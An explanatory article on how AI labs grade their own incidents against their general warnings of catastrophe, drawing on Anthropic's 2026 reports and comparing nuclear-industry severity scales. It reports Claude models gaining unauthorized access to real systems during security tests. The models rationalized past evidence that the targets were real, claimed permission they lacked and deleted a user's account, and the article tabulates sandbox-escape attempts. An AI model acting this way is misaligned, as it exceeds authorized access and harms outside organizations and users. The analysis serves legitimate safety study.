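# AI labs' warnings about danger and their judgments of their own incidents

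## What are general warnings and severity judgments?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence make two kinds of public statement about danger. A general warning is a statement that AI as a technology, or future AI, could cause grave harm. A severity judgment is a statement of how serious a particular AI failure was. The same company often issues both, sometimes in a single document.

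On September 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. Its researchers wrote that the models' actions had "remained within a narrow scope", with one copy of Claude acting alone each time and none trying to hide what it did. They also wrote that safety work has to mature faster than AI's abilities grow, which they gave as one reason Anthropic supports "pacing frontier AI development", a coordinated slowing of the most advanced work. In the closing section, they called the incidents "serious" and "valuable warning shots". A journalist could quote the assessment accurately in a story about a contained testing error or in one about a company frightened by its own product.

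### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their models increasingly work as agents, which run programs and use websites to pursue a task over many steps, rather than only answering as a simple chatbot would. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

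An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, often one that a developer runs before release. The four incidents all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common format in security training. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account of the events, describes how these exercises work. The model receives a fictional scenario and the task of breaking into another machine to retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that block misuse in its released products, to measure what the underlying model can do. That is safe only inside a sandbox, a computing environment that keeps the model away from real systems. Here the environment had a live internet connection, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built it knew.

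Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. It does not always cause damage, since even a badly misaligned model may hurt nobody if it runs in a well-built sandbox. When developers find misalignment, they report it in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and gives its test results and known faults. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy. It states which dangers the developer tests for and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a pause. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, a separate legal category.

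### How the two kinds of statement differ

A general warning is about a whole technology and mostly about harm that hasn't happened yet, while a severity judgment is about a single past event. An investigator can, at least in principle, check a severity judgment against logs and the accounts of the organizations whose systems the model entered. Nobody can check a forecast about next year's models that way, so readers have to weigh the argument and the person making it.

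General warnings and severity judgments also come from different people. Chief executives sign most of the prominent general warnings, and policy staff follow up. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12, 2026 calling for slower development, his head of public policy, Sarah Heck, added a call for a national law. Berkowitz (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the law would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Such statements are meant for legislators, foreign governments, rival companies and voters. Sometimes staff

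 speak first. In July, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter on being able to pace frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it.

The people who review the records write the incident reports. Anthropic's researchers wrote for technical readers. They released a transcript so that others could build on their analysis, and in July the company urged other labs to run similar reviews. The researchers also expected outside scrutiny, since Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to conduct its own investigation.

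The division of labour is not strict, since researchers sometimes give general warnings and executives sometimes judge particular incidents. Anthropic's researchers argued for pacing AI development in the middle of an incident report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke about a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test left their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In the same round of interviews, he went on to give a more general warning that the industry might have to pace AI development while society adapted.

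### What the warnings claim

AI companies' warnings of catastrophe vary widely in strength. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the best-known general warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement gives no date, probability or explanation of how extinction would happen, which probably helped it gather so many signatures.

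Amodei was more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a 38-page essay dated January 26, 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized his warning as a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence will cause civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well. Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. The security news site SOFX quotes an essay of his from early 2026 on a serious risk of an attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". His January warning was conditional, however, and he rejected what he called doomerism, the belief that disaster is inevitable. He said he believed deeply that humanity could prevail.

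In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain and warned of "loss of control". OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028 and treated it as both a goal and a risk. The news agency AFP reported both positions in *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, published in The Star.

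*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay, contains the most exact claim of the four and the nearest date. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents worked as a swarm, a large group acting together. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

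Other leaders responded within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). These posts endorsed a general direction but not the forecast about the internet. Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more guarded still. He said that AI's capabilities were advancing very fast and must not get ahead of safety measures, and that Amodei's proposal was worth considering, according to a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report (凤凰网, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026).

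Some of these warnings concern systems already in use, and others concern systems that do not exist yet. A failure in a current model is direct evidence about current models but only indirect evidence about later ones. The January essay and the June statements are mostly about future systems. Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, warned about a current one in September, when they wrote that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, showed a worrying decline in how much of its reasoning people can follow. 凤凰网 also relayed their warning.

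Amodei's September essay is about both present and future danger. He dates the acceleration that alarms him to "roughly this summer" and cites an incident that had already happened, but the catastrophe he describes would require more capable agents than the ones involved in that incident. He had thought it pointless to slow down in 2023, he explains, because the models of that time could not act as agents "in any coherent way", so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous models. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. On this account, the warning that he and others signed in 2023 was about later systems, and some of the conditions for that danger existed by 2026.

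### What "severe" can mean

Severity judgments are ambiguous because "severe" and "serious" have at least five meanings in these documents. A developer can accept that an incident was severe in one sense while denying that it was severe in another.

The plainest measure of severity is harm done, the damage an incident caused. By that measure the events of summer 2026 were small. Even Amodei conceded that at Hugging Face no one was hurt and "the economic damage was minimal". Harm done is also the measure the public uses first. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, observed that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". One likely reason is that crashes kill people and most AI failures so far have not.

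An incident can also be severe because of the harm it could have caused. A near miss does little damage but could have done much more under slightly different conditions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a news tracker that distinguishes AI incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The tracker's entry on Claude, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), treats the harm as having occurred, because a malfunction "directly caused" the unauthorized access.

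Judgments of possible harm depend on which condition one imagines changing. Amodei kept the misalignment of the Hugging Face agents fixed, raised their capability, and arrived at catastrophe. Anthropic's researchers kept Claude as it was, imagined the sandbox properly sealed, and concluded that their own incidents would not have happened. Both thought experiments are reasonable, but they lead to opposite impressions, and an author chooses which one to run. Amodei's version also stretches the idea of a near miss, since a much more capable swarm is more than a slight change in conditions.

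Loss of control is separate from damage and concerns whether people could still direct or stop the system. Anthropic's "narrow scope" passage is mainly about this. It states that Claude kept to the exercise it had been set, did not team up with other agents, and did not conceal evidence. But people can also lose control of a system because nobody is watching it. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic did not identify it until August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

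Misalignment shown is the part of severity that concerns the model's own conduct. A model that dismisses clear evidence that it is doing real damage shows misalignment even if the damage is trivial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also separates misalignment from harm. Its contents list one claim that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and another that unknown misalignment of a severe and pervasive kind is very unlikely. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The September researchers used "severity" less consistently. They defined it by outcomes in their analysis of training, but elsewhere they wrote that testing before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity", referring to the model's behaviour.

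Which incident ranks as worst can depend on what "serious" means. In July, Anthropic said the most serious impact came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, Anthropic's researchers were most concerned about a different incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had continued despite strong signs that it was on the real internet. The two rankings don't conflict, because the first is based on one kind of harm done and the second on misalignment shown, but a reader couldn't tell this from the word "serious" alone.

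The fifth meaning of severity is signal value, a term from risk research for how much an incident reveals about the chance of worse ones, regardless of the harm it did. "Warning shot" is the everyday phrase for an event with high signal value and low harm. Signal value links severity judgments to general warnings because it treats a past event as evidence about future ones. It is also the hardest of the five to grade, because the grade depends on what the grader expects to happen next. The Hugging Face incident will have more signal value for someone who shares Amodei's timetable than for someone who expects AI's abilities to level off.

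Observers can interpret a developer that gives general warnings about AI but grades its own incidents as mild in several ways. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", and a company's mild grades for the failures it knows best might seem to support him. A more worried observer could instead suspect that the warnings are sincere and the mild grades are public relations. Or the developer may mean both statements, about different things. Reading the statements more carefully helps only to a limited extent, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Anthropic reported finding no other cases of similar or worse severity after searching roughly 481 million transcripts, but outsiders cannot read those transcripts, apart from METR's partial access.

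## Can a lab warn of catastrophe and call its own failures minor without contradiction?

A lab can do both, and often it should. It can expect AI to cause a disaster one day without thinking that every failure before then is grave. The harder question is whether the lab lets its incidents count as evidence for or against its warnings, since a failure that hurt nobody can still be a reason to worry more.

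### Why the two statements are compatible

A general warning is usually a claim about a modest chance of something enormous, which implies little about any one failure. Suppose a lab believes there is a 5% chance that its systems will cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, and expects 1,000 reportable failures over that time. At most one of those failures will be the catastrophe, so each has, on average, a 1 in 20,000 chance of being it. The lab can find a 5% risk intolerable and still be right to call nearly every failure minor.

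Calling every incident grave would also do harm, because engineers and regulators have limited attention. They would be slower to notice an agent loose on the internet if the lab raised the same alarm over a misfiled document.

The warnings are also mostly about later systems, so Amodei could concede that the Hugging Face breach did little damage without weakening his forecast.

All of this is sound, but it does little to support a lab's judgment of its own incidents, because almost any two claims about different events are logically compatible. A smoker who says that smoking kills and that his own cough is nothing hasn't contradicted himself, but his doctor will still want to hear about the cough.

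### How a harmless failure can support the warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the doctor's point precise. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An observer starts with a 20% chance that current AI systems are hard to control. Then a model under test gets into a stranger's computer system, damages nothing and stops. The observer thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing an incident like this if the systems are hard to control. If they are not, the chance was 30%, because even a manageable system will sometimes get out of a badly built test environment. To find the revised probability, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the incident in that case, and then takes the "hard to control" share of the total:

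(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 43%

The observer now considers the bad case more than twice as likely as before, although nobody was harmed. The incident was three times as likely in the bad case (90%) as in the good one (30%), so it triples the odds of the bad case from 1:4 to 3:4. A second, unrelated incident of the same kind would triple them again and bring the probability to about 69%. Incidents that share a cause, such as one faulty test environment, are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

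If the incident is equally likely in both cases, at 30% each, the result is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24), or 20%, which is where the observer started. Such an incident is no evidence about control, even if it makes dramatic headlines.

A lab that blames an incident on its test environment is in effect claiming that the incident was as likely with a well-behaved model as with a badly behaved one. That may be true of the wrongly connected network, but it doesn't follow for what the model did once it was outside. A model that presses on after seeing signs that the target is real is plausibly more common if control is hard. The model's conduct can therefore be evidence about control even when the network error isn't, and a careful severity judgment would treat the two separately.

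The lack of harm can itself be good news. Suppose the 90% and 30% are the chances of any break-in, harmful or not, and that half of all break-ins would do serious damage if systems are hard to control, against one in ten if they are not. The chance of a harmless break-in is then 45% in the first case and 27% in the second, so the observer's probability that systems are hard to control rises to about 29% rather than 43%. The lack of harm cancels much of the increase, and with other numbers it could cancel all of it. A lab that points to the small damage therefore has a real but inconclusive argument.

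The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the likelihoods. Most disagreement about a particular incident is about the 30%, the chance that a manageable system would do the same thing. An observer who puts that figure at 80% would raise their estimate only from 20% to 22%.

### What "we expected this" means

Labs that have long predicted such incidents sometimes call them unsurprising when they happen, and this can be consistent with their warnings. Suppose a lab already thinks there is a 90% chance that its systems are hard to control. With the original likelihoods, it gave the incident an 84% probability, and afterwards its estimate that the systems are hard to control rises only to 96%. The lab can therefore honestly say that it learned little from the incident.

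The lab here is unsurprised because it had already accepted the bad news, so its calm is a reason for concern, though people can easily hear it as reassurance. Members of the public who began at 20% should still raise their estimate to 43%. A different lab might be unsurprised because it thinks such incidents happen with good and bad systems alike, and in that case the public has no reason to change its estimate. It therefore helps if a lab that calls an incident unsurprising explains why.

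Putting the prediction on record also helps. A lab that expected trouble and counts every incident as confirmation must also count quiet periods as evidence against its view. If it dismisses every quiet year as luck, it is no longer making a prediction. Had the 90% lab gone through the same period with no incident, its estimate should have fallen to about 56%.

### The main inconsistency, and three tests for it

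The most common mistake is for a lab to judge its warnings by the harm AI could do and its own incidents by the harm they did. Both judgments may be accurate, but together they ensure that no incident short of a catastrophe looks like part of the danger, because the harm done stays low until a catastrophe happens. Critics can make the opposite mistake by imagining the worst about each incident while dismissing the general warning because nothing terrible has happened yet.

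A lab can warn of catastrophe and call its own failures minor in good faith, since the executives who warn and the researchers who report failures may each judge severity by the standard natural to their job.

A reader can check whether the lab applies the same standard to its warnings and its incident reports. If it warns about possible harm, its incident reports should also estimate possible harm, including what the failure would have done with a more capable model or a more vulnerable target. The estimate should change conditions sparingly, since changing enough of them turns any event into a disaster. The lab can still conclude that the incident was minor. Amodei handled the Hugging Face breach reasonably well in this respect, because he presented the small actual damage and the large possible damage together.

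Another test is whether the lab has stated what would change its judgment. "We would have graded this as serious if the model had hidden its actions" is a useful statement, especially if the lab wrote it before the incident. In terms of the example above, the lab is publishing its likelihoods. The test also applies to the lab's general warning, because incidents can't be evidence for the warning if no run of good results would soften it.

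The last test is whether a lab's actions match the severity it published. They don't match if it calls a failure minor and then halts training for a month, or calls one serious and releases the next model on schedule. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face breach at least fits the alarm that Altman expressed. Actions are better evidence than words because a lab has to give something up to take them. They are still imperfect evidence, because some serious faults are easy to fix and companies also stop work on legal advice or to calm customers. A lab can pass all three tests for consistency and still be mistaken about the incident.

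### How the nuclear industry grades events that hurt nobody

Other industries faced this problem decades ago. In 1990 experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear Event Scale, which countries now use to tell the public how serious a nuclear or radiation event was. Each of its seven levels is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are called incidents and Levels 4 to 7 accidents. Chernobyl was a 7, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a 5, and an event in which one person dies of radiation is a 4.

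Raters score each event for harm to people and the environment, for damage to the barriers and controls that hold radioactive material inside a facility, and for failures of "defence in depth", meaning the layers of equipment and procedure that stand between a fault and an accident. The event's rating is the highest of the three scores, so a low score for harm does not reduce the rating when a safety layer fails.

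The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains why raters consider more than an event's consequences. Most events at nuclear sites are failures of equipment or procedure with no actual consequences. If raters looked only at consequences, they would rate all of these Level 0, and the scale would be "of no real value" for telling them apart. Harm can also understate the severity of a real accident. A quick evacuation may keep everyone's radiation dose small even though the plant is wrecked, so for large releases raters use the amount of radioactive material that escaped instead. A reactor core can also melt entirely within its containment and expose nobody outside, and the IAEA wants the rating to reflect the melt too.

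The scale does take actual harm into account. An event that only weakened the safety layers can be rated no higher than Level 3, "serious incident", and only if the failure of every layer could have led to an accident at Level 5 or above. The limit is lower for small hazards, such as the transport of a minor medical source. Raters can add one level if the event exposed bad procedures, a poor safety culture or a single cause that disabled several safeguards at once.

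An AI lab using a scale like this could call an incident both harmless and serious without contradiction, because the two words would fall under separate headings. The difficulty is setting the worst case. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on the worst that a given reactor or source can do, but people dispute the worst that AI can do, and a lab's general warning is its own estimate of that. A lab that warns of catastrophe has therefore, in effect, put its technology in the top hazard class, and it would be odd for it to grade a failed safeguard as though the technology were much less dangerous.

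Two of the scale's practices would carry over more easily. When information is limited, the IAEA recommends giving a provisional rating, then a final one with any differences explained, so revising a rating is normal. Also, officers appointed by member states post the ratings to the international system. But the scale excludes malicious acts and security events, and the IAEA warns against using it to compare the safety records of companies or countries.

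### Measuring how close an event came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further, with a precursor programme that estimates the chance that each near miss would have ended in damage to the reactor core. In 1978 a review group, the Lewis Committee, advised the agency to analyse possible accident precursors as they appeared. The Three Mile Island accident followed within a year, and the NRC set up the programme after an official inquiry called for a systematic study of operating experience.

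The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain events to the agency. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts adjust a risk model of the plant to match what happened. If a pump was out of service, they switch it off in the model. If the reactor had shut down unexpectedly, they start from the shutdown. They then estimate how likely core damage was under those conditions, allowing for repairs the crew might have made. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the time it lasted.

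An estimate of one in a million is generally enough to make an event a precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page sets the threshold at 1 in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress. The NRC does the calculation and publishes it, though the operator has 30 days to comment on the analysis.

In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some cables. One reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling, but the crew shut it down and cooled it by other means, and the core survived. Judged by harm to people, the fire was a minor event, but the NRC estimates that the chance of core damage was 40%, the highest figure on its list of significant precursors.

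A less spectacular entry on the list may be more instructive. On September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a pressure relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC later put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after the event, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation, and much of the core melted. More than 20 other events from before that accident score higher on the same list, so engineers could not have singled out the Davis-Besse valve from its score alone. But giving a harmless event a risk above zero gives an engineer a reason to study it.

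The programme's totals also give some support to labs that call most of their failures minor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the agency received 165 event reports in 2024, screened out 141 at the first stage and analysed the other 24. It identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection and had no event report. There were 74 precursors in the decade from 2015, and two of them, both losses of outside electrical power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Most failures were minor, but a count of injuries would have missed the two events that made up most of the risk.

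AI has nothing like this yet. The nuclear calculation depends on a detailed model of each plant and long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and no one has an equivalent for a language model working as an agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". One of the few attempts it mentions is by Mylius (2024), who had language models infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure to its causes. This method doesn't estimate how close an incident came to something worse.

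The OECD found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as AI incidents, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). Banking rules under the Basel II accord treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, and international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts a "harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, included only cases in which harm had occurred. A break-in that damaged nothing could appear in the database but not in that study, so an incident count may be low only because it leaves out near misses.

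### Why organizations find near misses reassuring

A grading scale is useful only if people are willing to treat a harmless event as bad news, and experiments suggest that they tend not to. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which the mission escaped failure partly by chance. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed.

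In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Participants who had been told about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who had not.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the participants were reasoning well, but their results fit this explanation poorly. If I don't know how often a fault leads to an accident, each harmless fault is some evidence that accidents are rare, which is why the observer in the earlier example went from 43% to 29%. The participants, however, felt that the situation was less risky without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggest that the feeling comes from association, because people remember the event as turning out fine, whereas the estimate comes from applying rules.

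The effect also appears in decisions about natural disasters, and among experts. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) tested the public alongside experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to a release on Newswise, participants who had been through a near miss with flooding bought less insurance than the others, and some bought none. Those who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate from the next one. The experts made the same choices as everyone else, which gives little reason to hope that AI researchers will be immune. However, these were decisions about imagined storms and missions, and no participant had a product to release or colleagues to protect.

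People inside an organization have further reasons to feel reassured. A manager who gets credit for a lucky escape has little reason to investigate it, and the boss who gave the credit has little reason to either. Tinsley has since written that organizations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of dysfunctional leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

The wording of an incident report can make the problem worse or better. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes near misses that people see as "resilient", because the system appeared to cope, from those they see as "vulnerable", because disaster almost happened. The same event can often be described either way, and people are more likely to take precautions when they see it as vulnerable. An AI lab that lists everything its model did not do, without saying what would have stopped it, is offering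 the resilient version, even if each item on the list is true. Its own staff will read that report too, and may take fewer precautions as a result. Dillon leaves open which view prevails in a group where people hold both, and a lab's safety and product teams are in roughly that position after an incident.

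## How did Anthropic grade its 2026 incidents, and why did a grade change?

Anthropic graded its best-known incidents of 2026 three times in six weeks, more severely each time. On July 30 it called them mainly an operational failure. On August 31 it also cited two faults in the models, and on September 9 it called the incidents serious. A month later it reported more unintended actions and graded them as minor, but still cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

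### The July grade

Anthropic made its first grade quickly. It began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had found three incidents by July 24, began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems in six of those runs, four of which involved the same company.

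Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic's main reason was that it had told the models in every run that there was no internet access, and had given them a capture-the-flag exercise, which by design involves attacking something. Claude therefore took the real systems it encountered to be part of the exercise, which Anthropic called arguably reasonable. The company added that no model had pursued a goal of its own or deliberately tried to escape, and that the safeguards in its released products would have blocked the attacks.

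If this argument were right, a well-behaved model would have done much the same, but some details in the July account already fitted it badly. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that, if this was the real internet, its plan was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then convinced itself otherwise. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and carried on. An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. All three had received the same false statement about the internet, so that statement alone can't explain why they behaved differently. Anthropic noticed the differences and drew the hopeful conclusion that more advanced models seemed to respond more appropriately, but it also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

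At the end of its July account, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report but called the two companies' incidents "quite different". OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment, whereas nobody had properly sealed Claude's environment. Anthropic had found its cases by searching its own records. It considered its failure mostly operational, and its newest model had stopped when it realized where it was.

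Outsiders saw less of a contrast than Anthropic did. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* put both labs' cases in "the same category of failure". In *30th July 2026*, an entry on his link blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called Anthropic's incidents "similar (albeit less impressive)". By September, two of Anthropic's four points of contrast had weakened, namely the operational grade and the newest model's decision to stop.

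### What happened in August

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own incident report. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a capture-the-flag exercise and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from October, says that AISI had switched the internet on deliberately, as was then its standard practice. This is the most important detail for the July grade, because it means nobody could blame the model's behavior there on a wrongly connected network. AISI's rate of about one run in five isn't really comparable with Anthropic's much lower 6 in 141,006, since many of Anthropic's runs may never have given the model an opening.

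By the end of August Anthropic had partly changed its assessment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that started in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run in outside firms' environments.

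Anthropic was already treating the problem as more serious than its July grade indicated. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. These were disruptive measures for a problem that it had described a month earlier as mostly a matter of network configuration.

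Anthropic also had a theory about the cause. Some training tasks are impossible to complete honestly, or easy to cheat on, and a model rewarded for cheating on them may learn to force its way past obstacles elsewhere. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the released models they tested did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic still could not name a single root cause.

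### What Anthropic withdrew in September

In July Anthropic had said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulations. On September 9 Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its reviewers had treated the models' written reasoning, in which Claude kept referring to a simulation, as a reliable record of belief. Anthropic said it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose quickly.

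It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish its task even when that could cause harm.

Anthropic also now reported two harms by Opus 4.7 that its July account had not mentioned. Besides getting into a company's database, the model had deleted a user's account and retrieved users' chat histories. The new detail about Mythos 5 was milder. Its actions had reached 15 outside systems, and Anthropic now believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that examine suspicious software, though the model had still got into one vendor's live database.

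The fourth incident also became public on September 9. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as bad.

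In the new case, an early version of Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic was less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model had tried eight times to abandon the exercise. A fault in Anthropic's harness kept it running. Anthropic had not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

### How researchers tested what the models believed

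The change of grade depends on a set of experiments, most of them on Mythos 5. Researchers first checked whether the model could tell real systems from fake ones. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the incident. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence in isolation but mostly failed to do so in the middle of the task.

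Researchers then replayed the incident from chosen points with altered evidence, a method called resampling. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Stronger signs that it was on the real internet raised that to about 88%, but it acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays either way. This result is the strongest evidence against the July judgment, because if a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it.

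One variation slightly supports the July view. When researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live and on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model would stop when it was certain the system was real, but not when it only had strong evidence. A reminder of which systems were in scope also stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the harmful step, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier.

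Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It usually recognised that its target was real but hardly ever checked whether it had permission. When researchers paused its run and asked, it agreed 89% of the time that the target was a real company, and 75% of the time it also claimed to have permission. When they asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not. More evidence that the target was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%.

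The best news in July was that the internal research model had stopped on its own. Researchers have since replayed the moment when it recognized a real company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been lucky. The researchers acknowledged that a small chance can add up. If each ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. But if a model that fails to stop once tends to keep failing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

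Researchers also used tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity. These gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down, but Anthropic treats the hints as inconclusive. The firmer results also have limits, because language models did much of the scoring and staff couldn't check all of it by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions, such as the 11% and the 88%, more than any single percentage.

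### Would newer models do it again?

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. In one scenario, a model could solve a capture-the-flag exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another scenario, set in ordinary software and data work, a model could not finish its task without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

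| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models at the time, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasized. The evidence for general progress is weaker. In the capture-the-flag scenario, both new models took severely harmful actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had. The improvement was clearer in the escape scenario. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but by its own count the older Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

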